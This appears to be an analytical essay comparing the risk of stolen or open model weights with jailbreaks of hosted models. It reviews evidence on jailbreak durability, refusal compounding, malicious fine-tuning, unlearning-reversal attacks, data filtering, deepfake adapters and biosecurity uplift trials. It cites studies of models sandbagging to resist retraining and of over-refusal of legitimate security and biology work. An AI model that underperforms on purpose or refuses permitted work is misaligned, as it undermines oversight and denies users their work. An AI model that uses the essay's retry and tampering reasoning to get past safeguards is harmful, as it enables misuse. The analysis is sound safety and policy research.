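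Evidence from hacking tasks suggests that a good jailbreak can preserve nearly all of a model's ability and reliability, even over a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. OpenAI tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of security tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.0 per cent of attempts with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. Even a slight loss at each step would have built up over hundreds of calls unless the model corrected its mistakes.

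With the safeguards on, though, the same attack succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, and after OpenAI strengthened them it never succeeded. The jailbreak left the model's ability intact, but the safeguards kept the attacker from using it. Before the fixes, an attacker running an unguarded copy would have completed about eight times as many tasks as one using this jailbreak, and the jailbreak tax would have accounted for almost none of the difference.

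Other jailbreaks did better against the safeguards. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests. Some worked for long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and appeared to preserve the model's abilities. AISI often needed only hours to develop them, but its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which an outside attacker can't. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

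### How refusals add up

A jailbreak that preserves the model's ability can still fail partway through a task. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has 200 steps and the jailbroken model has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing each one. The chance of finishing without a refusal is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, whereas an equally skilled model without safeguards would never refuse.

This argument for weights assumes that one refusal ends the job. If the attacker can retry a refused step once, the run fails only when both attempts at a step fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 at each step. The chance of finishing all 200 steps is then 0.9999^200, or about 98 per cent, which removes nearly all of the weights' advantage.

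The retry only works this well if the second attempt is independent of the first. If the model refuses a retry with probability q, the chance of finishing is (1 − 0.01q)^200, and q may be far above 1 per cent because whatever caused the first refusal is usually still there. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents over long tasks, measured how often models complied with a dangerous request under continued pressure after first refusing it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 8 per cent of its refusals, Haiku 4.5 after 47 per cent and Mistral Large 3 after 60 per cent. Using two of these rates as the chance that a retry succeeds gives a rough idea of how much persistence matters.

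| What happens after a refusal | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|
| The run ends | 13% |
| One retry, which succeeds 99% of the time | 98% |
| One retry, which succeeds 47% of the time (as with Haiku 4.5) | 35% |
| One retry, which succeeds 8% of the time (as with Opus 4.6) | 16% |
| One retry, which succeeds 99% of the time, but the third refusal closes the account | 67% |

One retry barely helps against a model that repeats its refusals as consistently as Opus 4.6. The last row shows that even if retries nearly always work, a run of this length produces two refusals on average. A provider that closes the account at the third refusal can therefore stop about a third of runs. If it closed the account at the first, the attacker's chance of finishing would fall back to 13 per cent. Refusals can also make later refusals more likely. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards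 are more conservative for accounts it considers higher risk.

In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the attacker's cost "increases exponentially" if every turn needs its own jailbreak. This is true if a refusal sends the attacker back to the beginning. With a 90 per cent chance of getting past each step, an attacker would need more than a billion attempts on average to get through 200 steps in a row. But if the attacker keeps the completed steps after a refusal, and each new attempt is independent, getting through all 200 takes only about 222 attempts at individual steps on average. The number of attempts then rises in proportion to the length of the task. So the claim depends on whether the attacker can resume an interrupted job and whether the provider lets the attacker keep trying.

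### Refusals in real agent runs

Refusals seem to build up over a task, but not at a steady independent rate. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone, using harmful instructions. GPT-5.4 refused 37.9 per cent of the time at the first step and 76 per cent over the whole task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 4.4 to 14 per cent. If every step had carried the same independent risk as the first, refusals would have reached those totals in three or four steps. Operating a phone normally takes more steps than that, so the refusals were probably concentrated in certain tasks or at certain moments. Several small open-weight models never refused.

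The wording of a task seems to explain some of this clustering. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, covers 16 combinations of model and agent software. These combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of legitimate research tasks, and between 1 and 62 per cent of tasks that hid a biological hazard. In most combinations the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did, and the filters reacted more to words such as "pathogen" than to the underlying biology. A filter may therefore block an attacker's task on every retry if it contains such words, and never if it sounds harmless.

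Models also refuse people defending computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusals in 12.2 per cent of 2,390 conversations from an authorised security competition, rising to 30.5 per cent when prompts contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload". These rates can't replace the 1 per cent in the calculation, because they count whole conversations rather than single steps and the users weren't using jailbreaks. They do suggest that an average refusal rate is a poor guide to any one task. If 1 per cent of tasks trigger a refusal at every step and the rest never do, the average is 1 per cent per step, but 99 per cent of tasks finish and retrying doesn't help with the other 1 per cent.

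Some hosted models rarely interrupt this kind of work. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro generally attempted offensive security challenges. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models that agreed to harmful tasks generally carried them out, and the main exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B. If an attacker is satisfied with one of these models, having weights would prevent few interruptions.

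The rules of a test can also make refusals look like a bigger obstacle than they are. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) stop at the first refusal that the test software detects, and on one of its benchmarks a refused attempt counts as a failure. These rules are reasonable for comparing models, but the resulting scores may understate what a persistent attacker could get.

Removing refusals doesn't necessarily produce a better agent either. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four small open-weight models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. Each version attempted 30 security tasks five times. The altered Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0 per cent of runs and the original in 0.7 per cent. Removing refusals doesn't seem to explain that gap, because the researchers saw no refusals from either version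 in these runs, and the altered one was also better at ordinary coding. The original Qwen2.5-Coder did better than its altered version, at 5.3 per cent against 2.0, and the altered Llama 3.1 couldn't use the tools properly. Changing a model's weights can evidently damage or improve it in ways unrelated to refusals. No version of any model solved the hardest tasks.

### Where a gap remains

The best jailbreaks barely reduce a leading model's accuracy on factual questions. An attacker who needs one such answer and already has a jailbreak that gets past the filters would gain little from the weights. The loss of accuracy is larger on problems that require a lot of reasoning, and larger still if the attacker has only a clumsy jailbreak or a weaker model to use it on.

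On long jobs, how much ability and reliability an attacker loses by relying on a jailbreak depends mostly on whether one jailbreak lasts from beginning to end. A person working through a problem over several weeks can reword a refused question or take it to another model. An agent running unattended needs a jailbreak that survives hundreds of steps while the provider watches the whole sequence. Providers are working to prevent this, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories". The reliability argument for weights is therefore strongest for long autonomous work, such as a hacking campaign, that only a well-guarded leading model can do, and weak where a person can step in whenever the model refuses.

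## Can someone who holds the weights make the model more dangerous?

The sceptic's first premise, that weights cannot give an attacker more than the model's own ability, is true of an attacker who only removes the refusals. Removing them reveals ability the model already has, and a perfect jailbreak would do the same. But if further training makes the attacker's copy better at a harmful task than the hosted model can be, even a perfect jailbreak won't match it.

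Let H be a model's score on some harmful task when it never refuses, and T its score after an attacker has trained it further for that task. The premise holds if T is about the same as H. If T is much higher, being able to train the model further is a good reason to want the weights. T depends on the attacker's data, computing power and skill as well as on the model, so the same model can have a low T for an amateur and a higher T for a well-funded team.

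### Removing refusals

OpenAI studied both kinds of change in gpt-oss-120b before it published the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0 per cent, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as the science test GPQA.

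The original model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. The increase therefore doesn't show that the training gave the model new expertise. In the hacking tests, the original model never refused, so removing refusals gained nothing.

OpenAI has since made GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of the leading model GPT-5.6 Sol, for vetted defenders (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI put its hacking ability in the same category as Sol's, "High" but not "Critical". These categories are wide, so two models in the same one can still differ a good deal. But fewer refusals evidently didn't make the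 model better at everything, since The Next Web reported that it did worse than Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI put down to shorter and less detailed write-ups.

### Knowledge that prompts cannot recover

Researchers have also developed methods, known as unlearning, to make a model forget a subject altogether. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well the forgetting lasts. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of weapons-related biology in Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, producing 65 altered versions. They then tried to recover it with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal activity.

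The scores below are percentages of correct answers on WMDP, the weapons-related biology test, where guessing gets about 25 per cent.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

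Representation rerouting best removed the knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. Prompts barely did better than guessing against it, but tampering recovered nearly all the knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Only the last method in the table withstood tampering, and the model had trouble writing fluently afterward. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. It did at least as well as a private prompt attack from AISI on 60.

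None of the versions in the table ended up meaningfully above the original model's 70 per cent, so tampering restored an ability rather than creating one, which is consistent with the ceiling premise. But the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow here, because an attacker limited to prompts would have got 28 per cent and one with the weights 66 per cent. The comparison may even overstate what prompts alone can achieve, since two of the prompt attacks used calculations on the model's weights, which an attacker using a hosted model couldn't do.

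This result comes from one small model, and it matters only if the developer of a hosted model has suppressed knowledge in this way. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that leading language models rely heavily on filters that run while the model is in use. Those filters leave the knowledge in the model, so an attacker whose jailbreak gets past them can still reach it.

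### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model worse

After removing gpt-oss's refusals, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had kept closed. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, as an upper bound on what someone could get by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. A real jailbreak may lose some accuracy, so if anything this comparison favours jailbreaking. For hacking they used the public version of o3, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. No other published experiment comes as close to a direct comparison between modifying a model's weights and jailbreaking a closed model.

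The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time. That is a generous budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. However, the assumed attacker couldn't have built a comparable model from scratch.

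For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, and gave it public and internal biology datasets. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text.

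| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point ahead | Above 63%, the 80th percentile of experts, but below their consensus score of 80% |
| Long questions about biological threats | Behind | Above their approximate score of 20% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | Behind | Below their median of 42% |
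| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | Behind | Below 36.4%, their 80th percentile |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio | About level on average | Not part of the comparison |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points behind | No measured human score |
| Simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | No measured human score |

The expert scores and the three-point gap in hacking come from the model card, which reports tests of the release version, while Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier one. gpt-oss's one-point lead may not mean much, because the model card shows o3 ahead on that test too. OpenAI also reported that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less thorough than o3 and less reliable overall.

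The training improved the biology scores substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. A jailbroken hosted model with web search already has both. The gain on professional hacking challenges was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work on its own, so a few hundred more hacking exercises were unlikely to fix them.

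Training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts, or having it choose between several possible next actions, added no more than four percentage points. Retrying helped only slowly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them.

So the sceptic was right about gpt-oss. Someone who could fully jailbreak o3 in August 2025 would have gained little from downloading OpenAI's open weights, even with a large budget to train them.

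### How far to trust the result

Wallace and colleagues thought they might have underestimated what the model could do. Their training sets were small and covered cryptography puzzles well, but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used simple tools, and other researchers had got better results from agents that delegate parts of a task. They also didn't train the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, which might have helped more than practice did.

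A model could also resist this kind of training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that researchers had taught to do badly on weapons-related biology whenever a tag in the prompt marked the question as a test. The researchers then retrained the models in a way that simulated OpenAI's method. The models improved on questions without the tag and got worse on questions with it. The set-up was artificial, but a developer who retrained such a model and saw no improvement could easily mistake its resistance for a limit on its ability.

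METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the gpt-oss experiments before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account of the review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or the decision to publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted five of its six most urgent ones as implemented. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it was the test most likely to determine whether OpenAI would rate a model's ability High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. The artificial errors in lab procedures were also a response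 to METR's request for training data more like the test.

METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High capability. In biology, High means roughly that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. This weakens OpenAI's claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High, because no outsider can check it. The lack of published criteria doesn't affect the comparison with o3, which depends only on the two models' scores.

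The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights. An attacker could download them and benefit from work they could not have paid for or done themselves.

### Why a stolen leading model is a different case

The gpt-oss experiment compared a weaker model's weights with a jailbreak of a stronger model, whereas a thief who took o3's weights would have had the stronger model too. The difference is easier to see if we split the advantage of holding a copy over a perfect jailbreak into two parts:

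T(copy) − H(hosted) = [T(copy) − H(copy)] + [H(copy) − H(hosted)]

The first bracket is what further training adds. The second is the copied model's lead over the hosted one before any training, and it is negative if the copy is behind. With gpt-oss the second bracket was negative, and training didn't add enough to make up for it. If a thief steals the same model that the API serves, the second bracket is zero. The first can't be negative, because a thief whose training goes badly still has the original file. So a thief can at least match a perfect jailbreak of that model.

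It is unclear whether they could do much better. While preparing the study, OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, a closed model, and METR read transcripts of the tests, but the published comparisons with o3 are for gpt-oss. The weak hacking results suggest that an outsider adds little to a model that its developer has already trained heavily, and this probably applies even more to leading models. The mixed results for GPT-5.6-Cyber suggest the same, although OpenAI built that version to help defenders, not to be as dangerous as possible.

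If training adds little, the attacker's choice of model matters much more than anything they do to it afterwards. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. That three-month gain was far larger than the gain from maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss.

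The models have also become far more capable than o3, which OpenAI judged to be below High in both biology and hacking. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both, including the smallest. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters switched off, and the models beat every human expert score on its fixed sets of questions. A thief therefore no longer needs to train the model to get past the level where the gpt-oss experiment ended. This doesn't by itself make weights more useful than a jailbreak, because both give access to the same model.

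A thief could also steal a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying the release of a model called Astra after it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. Until a model like that comes out, an attacker without its weights can only jailbreak a weaker model. The second bracket is then positive, and the weights are more useful than any jailbreak even if the thief never trains the model.

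### Image generators

Customisation has had a much clearer effect on image generators. A general-purpose image model is trained on few or no photographs of a private person, so fine-tuning it on photographs of that person lets it produce a likeness that no text prompt could have got from the original model.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 model variants on Civitai, a website where people share image models, that uploaders had labelled as depicting a celebrity. Together, these variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also examined about 2,000 deepfake variants of two popular model families, and 96 per cent depicted women.

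Most variants are LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights unchanged. According to online guides, making one takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card. People seem to make more deepfake variants when better base models come out. When Flux, a new open-weight image model, was released in August 2024, uploads of deepfake variants jumped. By December, 44 per cent of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai depicted real people.

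Hawkins and colleagues studied labels and download counts and didn't generate any images, so they couldn't tell how many people used the variants for sexual pictures. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity variants as "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent as "nude", but Civitai bans sexual images of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The evidence is more direct for abuse images of children. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet.

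Most users of these variants probably never trained anything. About 2,800 people uploaded the celebrity variants, and one person uploaded 975 of them. The variants averaged more than 400 downloads each. They are a real case of the situation in METR's hypothetical example of the biology start-up.

Hosted image tools aren't safe either. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. If a hosted tool accepts photographs and has weak safeguards, users may not need a custom model to make such images.

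Biology and hacking may not follow the same pattern. An image model lacks only a particular person's face, which 20 photographs can supply, and its user can see at a glance whether the training worked. Wallace and colleagues noted that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their biology data. A biological design also can't be checked by looking at it. Hacking is more like image generation in that software can check automatically whether an attack succeeded, but training on 264 exercises checked this way barely improved gpt-oss.

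### Customising a model without holding it

Attackers don't always need the weights to train a model, because some companies sell fine-tuning through an API. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten training examples removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a hosted model. Reinforcement learning is also available through an API. *Bait* (2026) covers harmful training through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, and proposes a defence against it.

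These services narrow the gap between the two routes but don't close it. The customer has to send the training data to a company, which can inspect it, test the finished model, or close the account. The company also decides which models customers may train and by what methods. Someone with the weights has none of these restrictions and can restart training as often as they like.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

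A developer can try to limit what any attacker can get from a model, with or without the weights, by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent while preserving their useful abilities.

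OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by removing refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and then comparing the two. They found no clear difference in biology. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed evidence that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering may be poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

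Filtering also has to survive further training by someone who wants the knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, and these resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Che and colleagues needed only 16 steps to undo unlearning. UK AISI, which took part in the research, described filtering as more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. Nevertheless, 10,000 steps on a model of that size cost only about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

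Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by how closely the predicted ranking matched laboratory results, with 1 as a perfect match. At the largest size, filtering out viral proteins lowered the score on those proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unaffected. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, although most of the effect came from a single family of viruses.

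The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. It took no more than 1.4 billion tokens of extra training, under half a per cent of the number used in the model's original training.

Recovery gets more expensive as models grow. At the same prices, it cost about $1 for the model with 150 million parameters. The largest model was 20 times that size and cost about 30 to 80 times as much to restore. If the trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than that would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This is a long extrapolation from a few small models, but the estimate is still far below the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

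These costs exclude finding the data, which was easy here because virus sequences are public. The tests measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, so the costs don't translate directly into danger. The attacker also needs some skill in training models, though GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can now help with this. It also describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers rather than stop them. Most specialised biology models have no safeguards to remove. Epoch AI found that only 1.4 per cent of the notable ones had any, compared with 95 per cent of leading language models.

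Filtering can also make weights more attractive relative to a jailbreak. It lowers H for everyone, but an attacker with the weights and the missing data can raise it again by retraining the model. Someone using a hosted model can only put the missing information in the prompt, which helps but requires finding the right material for each question. If the data are public and retraining is cheap, as with the protein models, filtering limits the person with a jailbreak more than the person with the weights. If the attacker can't get the data, filtering limits both, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models.

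## Do materials, skill and defences limit the harm either way?

The sceptic's second premise is that useful help from a model, whether it comes from a jailbroken chatbot or a stolen copy of its weights, would not be enough to make a biological weapon. The attacker would still need materials, equipment, money and the skill to do laboratory work that often fails, and would have to get past any defences.

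Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 work on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan have made the best-known case for relying on these later obstacles. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposed resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as a main defence against misuse. They apply the idea to biology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that AI may make information easier to get, but a biological attack also depends on materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Governments can make these harder to obtain by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures work whether the attacker has stolen weights, a jailbreak or a textbook. Restricting models relies on a single chokepoint, and they think it delays attackers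 by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind.

This argument supports building defences without claiming that the present ones are good enough. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. The research organisation RAND took a similarly conditional view in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), its report set out nine strategies and described the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable, provided governments, scientists, health agencies and technology companies develop the safeguards.

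*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access. It also pointed out that biological information does no harm until someone physically tests and releases something.

### How an obstacle changes the comparison

Suppose an attacker must first get good enough help, which happens with probability H, and then succeed at a physical step, which happens with probability P. The overall chance of success is P × H. In the table, which uses invented numbers, H is 50 per cent through a jailbreak and 80 per cent with the weights.

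| Chance of succeeding at the physical step | Overall success with a jailbreak | Overall success with the weights | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3 points | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 1.5 points | 1.6 |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| 100% (no physical step) | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 |

A difficult physical step makes the difference small but doesn't change the ratio, because P cancels when we divide one result by the other.

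The difference in the probability of success is the right measure for estimating harm. At 5 per cent, if a thousand people each tried once, the weights would lead to 15 more successful attacks. If one person tried, the expected number of extra successes would be 0.015, which is negligible for a small theft. For an attack that would kill a million people, it amounts to 15,000 extra expected deaths, so a small difference can still be a serious risk.

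The ratio is more useful when P is unknown, as is usual in biology, because it doesn't change with P. If laboratory automation doubled P from 5 to 10 per cent, the difference would double from 1.5 to 3 percentage points, but the weights would still make success 1.6 times as likely. The ratio alone can cause needless alarm, though, because a negligible risk multiplied by 1.6 is still negligible.

The premise therefore supports the sceptic only on the difference between stolen weights and jailbreaks. If laboratory work makes stolen weights nearly harmless, it makes jailbreaks nearly harmless too, and companies would have little reason to spend so much on filters against biological misuse. That may be true, but it is an argument against worrying about AI help in general, and it gives an attacker no reason to prefer one form of access over the other.

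The calculation also assumes that P is the same for both routes, which may be wrong, because a model can help during the laboratory work as well as before it. Suppose an unguarded copy answered every question and raised P to 8 per cent, while P stayed at 5 per cent for the attacker with a jailbreak. The overall chances would then be 6.4 and 2.5 per cent, and the ratio would rise to about 2.6. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the weapons-related test that Che and colleagues used, says that some kinds of knowledge help an attacker get round the obstacles to obtaining equipment and materials. Those obstacles therefore aren't fully separate from the knowledge a model can supply.

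The assumption can also be wrong in a way that supports the sceptic. If a jailbreak already gives a novice all the advice they can use, better advice won't change the outcome, and the ratio is 1.

### Is laboratory skill a reliable barrier?

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing laboratory work rather than reading about it, is less of a barrier than people who doubt the danger often suggest. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also report that three 2024 models, in conversation, gave them accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

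One of those models, Llama 3.1 405B, had published weights, while the other two, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were hosted. So even if Brent and McKelvey are right about the danger, their evidence doesn't show that an attacker needs weights. The evidence is also limited to conversations, which can show that instructions are accurate but not that a beginner could carry them out.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

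The first well-known experiment on AI help with such attacks tested planning rather than laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a chatbot as well. The teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. They used public models with safeguards on, and refusals hindered them, so the exercise can't show what an unguarded model would have added. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the study's limitations were serious enough that people should treat it as a guide to designing better studies rather than a conclusive result.

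### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which are external filters, but may still have had the refusals trained into them.

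Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

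The trial left out several obstacles a real attacker would face. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Inexperience still kept most of the 153 novices from completing the core tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, but nine did complete them, five of them without AI.

The trial suggests a limit on how much more the weights could have helped than a jailbreak, although it didn't compare the two. If a jailbroken model is at least as useful as having no model, then the weights can't improve on a jailbreak by more than they improve on the internet alone. With the unfiltered models as a stand-in for weights, the best estimate of that limit is a factor of 1.4, and a factor above 2.6 is unlikely. This applies only to novices using mid-2025 models that nobody had trained further for the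 task.

The main result also doesn't prove that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the 2025 models helped so little. If participants failed because they lacked practical skill, better advice would not have changed much, but if they failed because the advice was wrong, a better model might produce a different result.

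In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of assembling them, while a 2026 model got both right. Correct advice doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, but some of what looked like a lack of manual skill in 2025 was a lack of accurate information, which newer models have reduced.

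The AI Security Institute also found that non-experts who used leading models to write procedures for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 34 per cent with AI.

AISI also tested how well models answer questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and the best scored almost 90 per cent higher than human experts. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though they may simply have been more motivated. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of use and success at growing cells. It is hard to say why the results differ, because AISI doesn't give success rates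 for its laboratory studies or say whether the models' safeguards were active.

### Experts with an unrestricted model

Developers' own trials more closely match the situation of an attacker who has stolen the weights, because participants often use a helpful-only model. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which five teams used such a version to plan catastrophic biological scenarios. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but the least in acquiring materials and producing the agent. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan.

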